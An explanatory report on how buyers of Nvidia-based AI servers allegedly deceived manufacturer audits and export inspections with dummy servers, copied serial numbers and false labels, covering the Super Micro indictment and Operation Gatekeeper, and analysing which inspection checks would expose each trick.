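# How fake servers can deceive inspections of AI hardware, and which checks resist it

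## What an inspection of AI servers has to establish

In an inspection of AI hardware, a manufacturer, reseller or government visits a data centre or warehouse to check that restricted servers are where their buyers say they are. The visitor mostly sees labelled boxes or metal cases, and correct labels do not show that there are working chips inside. In a criminal case unsealed in March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that three men staged thousands of dummy servers (non-working physical replicas) for inspection after the real machines had gone to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).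 The charges against the other two are allegations.

### The hardware and the licence

The chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of such calculations. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the New York indictment, lists three GPUs, the H100, H200 and B200, all from the American company Nvidia.

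A GPU can't do useful work by itself, so a server maker mounts several of them, commonly eight, in a heavy metal case with ordinary processors, memory, network ports, fans and power supplies to form a server. Operators slide servers into racks, which are tall cabinets that hold many machines and supply them with power and network connections. A data centre is essentially a building full of racks. GPUs make up most of an AI server's cost, but nobody can see from outside the case whether they are there.

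Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build servers with its chips, and those companies sell the servers to data centre operators directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains. By the time a server reaches a warehouse in Southeast Asia, Nvidia may know the buyer only from other companies' paperwork.

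Diversion means sending controlled hardware to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed, and it is lucrative. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. His company had almost no assets. The US Attorney in Houston said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) that more than $50 million in wire transfers with ties to China paid for the purchases. The sums alleged in New York are much larger, with $2.5 billion of servers sold to one Southeast Asian company over 2024 and 2025 and at least $510 million worth diverted to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

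The H100 and H200 have both civilian and military uses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The military uses are the official reason for the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, has restricted advanced chips and the servers containing them since October 2022. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS argues that China uses such systems to speed up military planning and logistics and to improve the calculations used to design weapons, including nuclear weapons.

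Broadly, anyone who wants to send these chips to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department. The requirement applies to the hardware wherever it is, so a company in a third country that receives a server and ships it onward needs a licence too. The requirement is not quite a ban, and the policy behind it changes. Tom's Hardware noted in *Super Micro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* that some of the servers in the New York case might have qualified for approval by the time the article was published.

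The list of destinations that require a licence also changes. According to the National Law Review (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts American-headquartered end users whose suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, again with exceptions.

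That rule also covers renting out chips, which no warehouse visit could detect. For some years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A genuine server can therefore be running where its buyer declared it and still break the rules because of who is using it. An inspector would have to check customer records to find that out. Inspecting the machine itself settles narrower questions, which are still difficult.

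### Who inspects, and what they do there

In a company audit, a manufacturer or seller checks that its customer still holds the hardware it bought. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia, according to a report relayed in Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*. BIS's 2025 guidance tells suppliers to get a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers, and recommends as best practice that they confirm this by visiting the site or sending independent certified auditors. A company has no power to search a customer's premises. Customers let it in because they want the next shipment, and the company usually wants to make that sale too.

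The government's version is the post-shipment verification, a visit after export to confirm that the goods are with the declared end user, meaning the party that is supposed to own and operate them. BIS has an equivalent for the period before shipment, the pre-license check, and calls the two together end-use checks. The procedure appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a review of the controls on Russia and Belarus. It runs roughly like this:

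1. A specialist goes through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports and picks a shipment that looks risky.
2. The specialist asks the exporter for paperwork: the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or invoice, and if possible a technical description and pictures of the product.
3. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company, or both that a check is coming, and the visiting officer arranges a date with them and the US embassy.
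4. The officer visits the site, tries to account for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs.
5. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

In practice, inspectors account for servers by counting them and comparing their serial numbers with those in the shipping records. The New York allegations fit this, since people would move serial-number stickers onto replicas only if they expected someone to read them. A company auditor with a customer list and a camera does much the same check. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the alleged schemes had deceived federal authorities and his company's compliance team.

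Advance notice weakens these inspections, though the reasons for giving it are understandable. An American officer has no general right to enter a warehouse in another country, and a company that needs its customer's cooperation can hardly force its way in. But each day between the notice and the visit gives somebody time to change what the inspector will see.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists three possible ratings for such a visit. "Favorable" means the end user is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company would not cooperate or the officer could not determine what had become of the item.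 The audit covers China and Hong Kong, where under 1 percent of exported items get a visit.

A favourable rating is therefore a strong claim, because it covers how the end user is using the goods. Matching labels on sealed boxes can't show that. As the auditors describe them, the definitions set no minimum for how closely an officer must look before recommending the top rating. A strict officer who had seen only labels could reasonably choose "unverified", but a busy one might not.

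### Where a server's identity is kept

Much of a visit consists of comparing numbers, so it matters where the numbers are. A server's serial number is on stickers, usually one on the shipping box and another on the case. These are convenient because the same number is in the invoice and the shipping file, and an inspector can read it without unpacking or switching on anything. But the stickers are adhesive paper or plastic, and someone can move, copy or replace them, which is called relabelling, without access to the electronics.

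A working server also stores a serial number electronically, which software can read. This is better evidence than a sticker because the machine has to be switched on, which is impossible with an empty replica. Still, the number is stored data, and people who control a computer can often change its data or what its software displays. Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* (December 2024) reports that smugglers in some cases had altered serial numbers in the servers' operating system. The account goes back to a single news report, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice was, but it is enough to show that an inspector should not treat a number on a screen as proof.

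The third form of identity is a cryptographic device key, a secret number that is held inside one chip and identifies it. In a procedure called remote attestation, an inspector sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses the key to sign its reply. Anyone who copies a serial number can display it again, but a signed reply copied from an earlier challenge will not fit the next one.

Even if the cryptography is secure, the key identifies a GPU, while the invoice lists a server, which may contain eight GPUs. Unless the manufacturer recorded which GPUs went into which server, the inspector can confirm that a GPU is genuine but cannot tell whether it came from this sale.

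### Five questions

"Are the servers there?" sounds like one question. An inspector who wants to rule out diversion needs answers to five:

1. Is an object there?
2. Is it the one that the manufacturer sold?
3. Does it work?
4. Has it stayed there between visits?
5. Is there anything undeclared somewhere else?

An inspector has to check both that a server is the right machine and that it works, because either can be true without the other. A genuine case with its GPUs removed is, in a sense, the object that the manufacturer sold, but it does not work. An older, unrestricted server with a false label may work perfectly. Looking inside the case and running the hardware helps detect both problems, but only covers the few hours of the visit. A buyer could show an inspector ten real servers on Monday and truck them away on Tuesday, or show the same ten at two addresses in different weeks. To learn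 what happened between visits, an inspector needs something that keeps working after the inspector leaves, such as regular contact with the chips or a tamper-evident seal, which shows whether anyone has opened or moved the equipment.

The question of whether there is undeclared hardware differs from the others because even a careful inspection of the declared site cannot answer it. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the visit. A manufacturer checking on one order can mostly ignore it and ask about its own machines. A government that wants to know the total computing power of a company or country cannot ignore it, since every server on the declared list might be in order even if the list is incomplete.

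Suppose a company has bought ten servers. An auditor checks their serial numbers against the labels on ten boxes, and all ten match. The auditor would get this result in each of the following five situations.

| What is true | Labels that match | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten genuine servers, in working order, stay on the site | 10 of 10 | Nothing |
| Ten dummy servers carry the original labels, and the real ones are abroad | 10 of 10 | They are not the machines sold, they do not work, and the real ones are elsewhere |
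| Ten genuine cases have had their GPUs removed | 10 of 10 | They do not work, and the chips are elsewhere |
| Ten genuine servers leave the day after the visit | 10 of 10 | They do not stay |
| Ten genuine servers stay, and forty more stand in a building nobody declared | 10 of 10 | There is undeclared hardware elsewhere |

The auditor's notes are identical in all five cases. The count shows only that ten labelled objects were in the room that afternoon, which settles whether an object is there but leaves the other questions on the list open.

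Suppose the auditor begins 80 percent confident that the buyer is honest, and the alternative is a buyer who has put the original labels on dummies. An honest buyer and a careful cheat both produce ten matches practically every time. By Bayes' rule, the auditor's confidence after the count is 0.8 × 1 divided by (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1), which is still 0.8. If half of all cheats are careless and would have left a gap or a wrong number, it rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The percentages are invented, but in general a label count is useful only to the extent that cheats are careless. It is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and some cheats surely are careless, but it is not enough when a single order may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

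The obvious next step is to open a box and switch the server on, which would immediately expose an empty replica. This is difficult in a warehouse because an eight-GPU server of this class draws about ten kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. Buyers can have innocent reasons for keeping servers in boxes, such as a half-finished data centre. But BIS lists it as a red flag when the data centre that is supposed to receive the chips cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run them. An inspector who finds servers in storage can at least ask where the buyer plans to install them.

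## Copied and replaced labels: customer checks in 2024 and Operation Gatekeeper

There were signs before the New York case that buyers were preparing their labels for inspectors. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that some customers were using copied serial numbers to get past the spot checks Nvidia had requested from Super Micro and Dell. The copied numbers made other hardware pass for the servers that had been sold. A year later, federal prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into an alleged scheme in which workers hid Nvidia's labels under those of an invented brand, so that the hardware would pass for something else.

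### The December 2024 reports

The Information relied on unnamed sources. According to Quartz, a person close to the Commerce Department described Nvidia's request, and a person close to Super Micro described the copied serial numbers. According to ThePrint, some customers duplicated the serial numbers of Nvidia-based servers they had bought from Super Micro and attached the copies to other servers they had access to. Business Standard reports that five people involved in smuggling told The Information they had so far escaped detection in Super Micro's recent inspections.

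Nvidia replied by email that it insists on strict compliance from customers and partners, and that unauthorised resale would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". This statement of policy does not address the serial numbers. The subject came up again in March 2025, when Singapore was investigating possible fraud over servers shipped there. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro did not immediately respond to questions sent outside US business hours, Fortune reported. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips".

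This evidence doesn't show how common the practice was. The five smugglers who say nobody caught them are a poor sample, because those who were caught had less reason to talk to a reporter, and smugglers may boast. The person close to Super Micro was in a better position to know what the company's audits had found, but also had a reason to describe the tricks as hard to catch. Still, that person knew about the copied numbers, so presumably somebody had noticed a few of them or heard about them from a customer.

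### What exposes a duplicate number

Suppose a buyer receives ten servers numbered 1 to 10, sells them abroad with their labels still on, and sticks copies of the labels on ten older servers it already owns. An auditor with a list of the ten numbers will find each one exactly once. Reading the labels more carefully won't expose the swap, because a serial number contains no secret and a good copy shows the same number.

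The buyer can be caught because number 7 is now in two places, but only if someone compares the auditor's record with a record from the second place. That second record might come from an audit of another customer, a repair request, a police seizure or a serial number traced through a warranty database. Different organisations tend to hold these records. Super Micro and Dell each have their own audits, while BIS has shipping files and its visiting officers' reports. Even many duplicates can therefore go unnoticed unless the organisations' records are combined.

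The odds of exposure depend on how often diverted machines turn up in any record. If *n* machines are diverted and each independently has probability *q* of turning up, the probability that at least one duplicate appears is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.5 percent, ten diverted servers give about a 5 percent chance of exposure, and 200 give about 63 percent. If diverted machines never turn up in a record, the chance is zero no matter how many there are.

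These values of q are invented, and the calculation probably overstates the chance of detection. An American company's auditor is unlikely to inspect a server smuggled into China, and the server's new owner has good reason not to ask the manufacturer for a repair. Machines shipped together will tend to be found together or not at all, so their chances of being found are not independent. The formula also assumes that somebody is comparing the records.

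Dates also matter, because a server can lawfully move from one site to another and leave the same number in two files. If the sightings are a year apart, the server may have been resold. Sightings on different continents in the same afternoon need explaining, though one of them could be a typing error. Investigators can use duplicates to decide which numbers to look into, but somebody still has to examine both machines to find out which one the manufacturer sold.

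The stand-in server's own serial number, hidden under the copied label, can be a second clue. If that number is on another supplier's audit list, that supplier's auditor will find the server missing. A buyer can avoid this by using old machines that nobody audits.

The number stored in the electronics may not reliably identify the server, since smugglers reportedly altered that too in some cases. A cryptographically signed response from the chip would be harder to fake.

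### Operation Gatekeeper

The relabelling in the Texas investigation happened before the goods left the United States. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, the network got its GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer. They allegedly claimed the goods were for users in the United States or countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. The GPUs then went to American warehouses, where a group of "engineers" came to test and inspect them.

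O'Neill alleges that the testing was a pretence. He says that Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, hired the engineers to replace labels and organised them through a chat group whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent spent about an hour in a New Jersey warehouse and watched two of the engineers put SANDKYAN labels on Nvidia baseboards, the large circuit boards that each hold a server's GPUs, usually eight of them. One of the men told the agent in Mandarin that they had to cover all the original Nvidia labels for "export purposes". When the agent said he had thought they were there to test the products, the man answered that the products had no problems.

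Agents searched for a company or brand called SANDKYAN and found nothing. When they returned the next day, the boxes had new serial numbers and QR codes and the description "Adapter Group". Somebody had also put fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape. A seal is only useful if the next person to handle the box knows what it should look like. The agents took the goods away that day.

The false labels matched false paperwork, so an officer who compared one of the boxes with its export declaration might well have moved on to the next box. From March 2025 a New York shipping company had been filing declarations for "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". The company declared that the goods needed no licence, left the export classification code blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. O'Neill also found a shipping document for 23 pieces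 of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" bound for Hong Kong, and agents believe these pieces were Nvidia GPUs.

The evidence for the relabelling is much stronger than in the 2024 reports, because a federal agent watched it happen. The evidence for Gong's part in it relies more on translated chat messages and on the account of one engineer, whom agents interviewed after arresting him for entering the country unlawfully. O'Neill wrote his statement to show probable cause for a charge, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

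### The buyer's own inspection

The people waiting for the goods did not know that the government had them and concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a second BIS agent's statement, one of them offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the goods but wanted them inspected before paying.

Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company with a parent in Beijing, helped find six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. Another participant asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention China, and Yuan replied "Alright". The inspectors were working for the buyer and were not part of a company audit or a government check.

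On 27 May, with undercover agents watching, they opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory that included photographs of Nvidia's labels and of baseboards with the SANDKYAN labels. After they finished, the buyer's side wired the $1 million to an account that the US government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, and BIS agents openly detained the shipment.

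The inspectors' inventory and the government's can be compared:

| Buyer's inventory | Government's inventory |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown part and model |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Super Micro servers |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of ten H200 units |
| **179 entries** | **179 entries** |

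The totals are the same, but Fox attributes the 23 unknown baseboards to "label modifications", so federal agents could not identify them exactly even with the boards in their possession. The buyer's list probably identifies them, since 20 and 23 add up to 43 and the A100 is an older restricted Nvidia GPU. The buyers had kept a record of what was under the false labels, and they did not trust labels when their own money was at stake. A manufacturer's auditor who also opened every box and compared the contents with a photograph would learn much more than one who only read the labels.

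After the seizure, according to Fox, Yuan and his colleagues discussed telling BIS that his company was the buyer, which meant choosing another company to name as the seller. A planning document warned that one possible seller was a shell company that would not pass close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. It also listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices they would have to fill in afterwards. Yuan doubted this would work, because the dates on the existing documents were wrong. Records that a seller or shipper already holds are therefore better evidence than a file the buyer assembles on request.

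A label check could easily have failed on a smaller batch of 85 A100 GPUs. An employee of Yuan's company who was cooperating with the government told agents about the GPUs, which were in the company's Virginia office. Fox says the employee removed the Nvidia labels on instructions from the network, and that Yuan objected to adding false ones. When agents found the GPUs at a New Jersey warehouse a few days later, somebody had labelled them "Contactor controllers". After that visit, the destination on the paperwork changed from Germany to Taiwan. Agents eventually opened all 26 boxes and counted the GPUs, but they knew which pallet to follow because of the informant and the shipping records.

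### The money, the pleas and the trial

Several figures in this case are close to $50 million and easy to confuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas says the operation seized more than $50 million in GPUs. Wire transfers from China to Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, also totaled more than $50 million. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that about $50 million worth of chips reached China and another $160 million worth were stopped. Prosecutors say Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, but don't separate completed exports from attempted ones.

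Fox values the New Jersey goods at about $30.3 million and the 85 GPUs from Virginia at about $663,000, which leaves at least $19 million of the seizures unaccounted for. CyberScoop reports that BIS investigators seized a shipment of GPU baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes the $50 million as technology and cash, so part of the remainder may be cash.

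Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Agents arrested the other two men, Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December, and both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Gong faces up to ten years if convicted of conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to twenty if convicted of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act.

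Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to vetted customers in China. One defendant's lawyers argued that records of Trump's deliberations might help prove their client innocent, and prosecutors replied that the exports had no licence at the time. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the department to hand over non-public White House material and postponed the trial without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the demand late on 15 June.

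That dispute was about what prosecutors must disclose to the defence, and it did not lead the court to exclude any evidence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a December 2026 survey of five prosecutions, mentions one decision excluding key evidence but does not identify the case, so it does not show that Gong or Yuan won such a ruling.

### Filling a gap and leaving one

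The customers in the 2024 reports expected an auditor to look for particular numbers, so they made sure the auditor would find them. The alleged Gatekeeper network instead labeled its boxes "adapters" to avoid giving export officers a reason to stop the shipments.

Different checks therefore catch copied and replaced labels. Comparing records across sites can expose a copied number, but would do little against SANDKYAN labels with newly invented numbers, because those numbers have no duplicates. Opening the box works well against these labels, because the hardware inside is still a restricted Nvidia board and someone who knows what one looks like can recognise it. This check is less reliable against a copied number if the substitute is a similar server.

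Replacing the labels also gets a smuggler past only one kind of inspection. A board labeled as an adapter can leave the country, but the seller still has the original serial number on file, and an auditor who visits the declared buyer will find nothing to match it. A smuggler who expects both kinds of inspection has to disguise the real machine and put something in its place. Prosecutors in New York allege that both happened in one case. They say the real servers went to China in unmarked boxes, and The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes serial-number stickers being put on dummy servers.

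## The company audit of August 2025

In the New York case, *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, prosecutors allege that a buyer in Southeast Asia passed a manufacturer's audit in August 2025 by showing dummy servers in its warehouses, with help from two of the manufacturer's people. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Super Micro acknowledged its connection to the case on the day the court unsealed the charges.

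Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Prosecutors describe Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in the Taiwan office, but the company's statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), lists him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and a "fixer".

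All three were charged with conspiring to break export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

### Company-1 and the route to China

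The indictment identifies the buyer only as Company-1. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to order servers as though for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company there allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

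Company-1 quickly became an important customer of Super Micro. According to the indictment, as recounted in Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, it brought in $99.7 million in Super Micro's 2024 financial year, making it the company's 11th-largest customer. The Wire China estimates that Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases over 2024 and 2025 made up roughly 5% of what Super Micro earned in that time.

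In January 2025 the US government announced new export restrictions starting on 13 May. Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Sales to China already required a licence, so the deadline presumably mattered because it threatened deliveries to Company-1 itself. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted that spring went to China between late April and mid-May.

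Other messages bear on what Liaw knew. Gerut reports that in March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and Liaw replied with several sobbing emojis. A jury could read that as fear of getting caught, but a defence lawyer would probably say that an emoji proves very little and that salespeople always hurry before a deadline.

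Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, has identified Company-1 as OBON Corp of Bangkok and named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Star, *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba when Quartz (2026) covered the report.

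### Holds, leases and a "friendly" auditor

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. A customer under a hold can't get more servers until someone lifts it. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds removed.

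Chang also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. BIS tells sellers to ask about a buyer's space, and a signed lease looks like a good answer. But the compliance team would have learned more by phoning the landlord, or by asking the data centre's operator how much electricity the site could supply.

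The first audit took place in late 2024. Chang, a manager in the sales office, allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to audit his customer. Super Micro's accounting firm, EY, had resigned in October, the Justice Department was looking into the company's accounts, and Nasdaq was threatening to delist its shares. These problems do not explain how Chang came to have a say in choosing the auditor.

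An outside commentator told Fortune (2026) that Super Micro's compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. That seems a little unfair, because the compliance staff had stopped shipments and asked for an inspection. If the indictment is right, they suspected the right customer, but colleagues who wanted the sales to continue influenced how the company investigated.

### Three warehouses and 2,107 units

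Super Micro scheduled a second, more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by setting up dummy servers in Super Micro boxes at Company-1's warehouses. According to Gerut, Sun said the job would need about 100 people plus forklift operators, and he arranged meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say how much notice Company-1 received, and Gerut does not say either. The company must have had time to book a hotel and hire workers, which suggests at least several days. It also had to obtain the replicas, which probably took longer than moving them into place. Short notice would therefore have hurt the scheme most before the first staging, because by December, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect, Company-1 could reuse some of the replicas.

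*Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that, on the day of the audit, Sun took photographs and videos of the staged servers for one of Super Micro's compliance auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. Since this was only one of the auditors, another may have gone inside. If nobody did, Super Micro's check consisted of looking at images supplied by someone working for the people deceiving it.

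Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw answered "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days, according to Gerut's account of the indictment.

The number 2,107 comes from a message between two of the accused. It is probably an accurate count of the units the audit covered, since Sun had little reason to mislead Liaw, but it doesn't show how many were dummies. Gerut writes of hundreds of dummies in August, while prosecutors speak of thousands staged for the compliance team. Both could be true if some of the 2,107 units weren't dummies, or if the prosecutors' figure covers more than one occasion.

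The number of real servers is also unclear. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* spoke of "hundreds of servers" going to China. If that means fewer than a thousand, including the $510 million worth from the spring of 2025, the spring servers cost more than half a million dollars each on average. That is possible for the newest models, but the official may have been speaking loosely.

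The audit may not have reassured the government. Quartz reports that BIS froze all outbound shipments to Company-1 "within days" and that the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026. The date of the freeze is uncertain because Quartz describes the dummy servers and the friendly auditor together, whereas Gerut places the auditor in 2024 and the dummy servers in August 2025.

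### What the audit could establish

An inspector has to answer five questions to rule out diversion. The auditor's presence alone would have helped answer only one of them, whether an object is there.

Pictures are weak evidence of what a warehouse holds. They show only that some objects were in some room at some time, and the sender chooses what to leave out of the frame. Two pictures of one stack, taken from different ends, can pass for two stacks. An auditor walking through the three warehouses could have ruled out this double counting. According to the prosecutors, however, the dummies really were there, so the auditor would have counted them correctly and still mistaken them for real servers.

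The auditor's ability to tell whether the objects were the ones Super Micro had sold depended on what the auditor compared. The published accounts describe replicas in Super Micro's boxes for the August audit, and people moving serial-number stickers before the December inspection. It isn't clear whether the labels in August would have matched Super Micro's records. Checking them against those records would have exposed the scheme if they didn't match; otherwise, someone would have had to open a few boxes to find the replicas.

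The total would also have been worth checking against Super Micro's own sales records, since a count is useful only when compared with the number of servers that should be there. If each server cost $500,000, though prices vary a lot with the GPUs inside, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers, and 2,107 is about two fifths of that. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because some purchases may have come after August and the audit may have covered only certain orders.

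Even if the warehouses lacked the electricity to switch on a server, an auditor could have asked about power without leaving the office. At about ten kilowatts each, 2,107 AI servers need roughly 21 megawatts, before cooling. A company about to switch on that much equipment has a contract with an electricity supplier and a building with transformers to handle the load. It also has a strong reason to hurry, because at the same assumed price, more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware is going out of date in boxes. The auditor should have asked why all 2,107 units were in storage before checking their labels.

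The audit happened only once, so it couldn't establish whether servers stayed where they were. The servers allegedly diverted in the spring were gone months before August. But Company-1 had received them first, so an auditor who arrived in the week of delivery might have tested genuine machines and passed them shortly before the logistics company came to repack them.

The audit also did not cover hardware elsewhere, although in this case the undeclared location was allegedly China and the hardware there was Super Micro's own.

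### Help from inside the seller

A company audit depends on the auditor wanting to find the problem, so a better test helps less if the buyer can get a sympathetic auditor.

Let *c* be the probability that a cheating buyer gets an auditor who will ignore the cheating, and *d* the probability that an honest auditor detects the dummies. The buyer then passes with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). If *c* is 30 percent and *d* is 50 percent, the buyer has a 65 percent chance of passing. Raising *d* to 90 percent lowers that chance to 37 percent, and even a perfect test lowers it only to *c*, or 30 percent.

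The 30 percent is invented, and in the alleged scheme the true figure would have been much higher. It can exceed the share of a company's auditors who are corrupt if a manager on the buyer's side chooses who goes. Even if only one auditor in fifty would accept a day of free entertainment and a folder of photographs, the manager can send that one. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged the friendly auditor in 2024 and worked with Company-1's executives to manage auditors' access.

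Liaw's alleged role was different. A co-founder with a seat on the board can pressure a compliance officer without mentioning smuggling. He can say that an important customer is waiting and that the delay is embarrassing the company, and both may be true. The compliance officer then has to weigh a suspicion about paperwork against the wishes of someone far more senior.

There is still a reasonable case for letting sellers do the checking, because they know their products, have the sales records, and can refuse the next shipment. They also have a strong financial reason to catch diversion early. Super Micro's shares fell 33 percent on the first trading day after the indictment. But shareholders bear that loss later, while the people who bring in an order get credit for it immediately. Someone at the company therefore has to be able to overrule the sales staff in the shareholders' long-term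 interest.

Using outside auditors, an option BIS recommends, would take the friendly colleague out of the audit. Some conflict of interest would remain, since a firm paid by the seller may hope to be hired again. Who picks the auditor, who knows the date in advance and who pays for dinner seem to matter more than whether the auditor comes from outside. A company could keep the sales office out of all three at little expense, and it could require the auditor to take the photographs personally at no cost.

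Super Micro had experience with a similar scheme. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, which it had shipped through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. Its fines and settlements with three government departments came to about $455,000, and it set up an in-house export control programme. The authorities did not charge or name Liaw, so the case is not evidence about his conduct. Because of that case, however, the company had known for two decades that a buyer in a permitted country might be a front.

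### Super Micro's response

Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun on the day of the indictment. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In a letter to stakeholders, Liang presented the company as a victim of the scheme.

In April 2026 the board's independent directors opened an investigation. Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee, ran it with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. It was the company's second internal investigation in less than two years, as National Law Review points out. The earlier one followed EY's resignation and covered export control compliance and the rehiring of former employees, among other subjects. Liaw had himself left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023.

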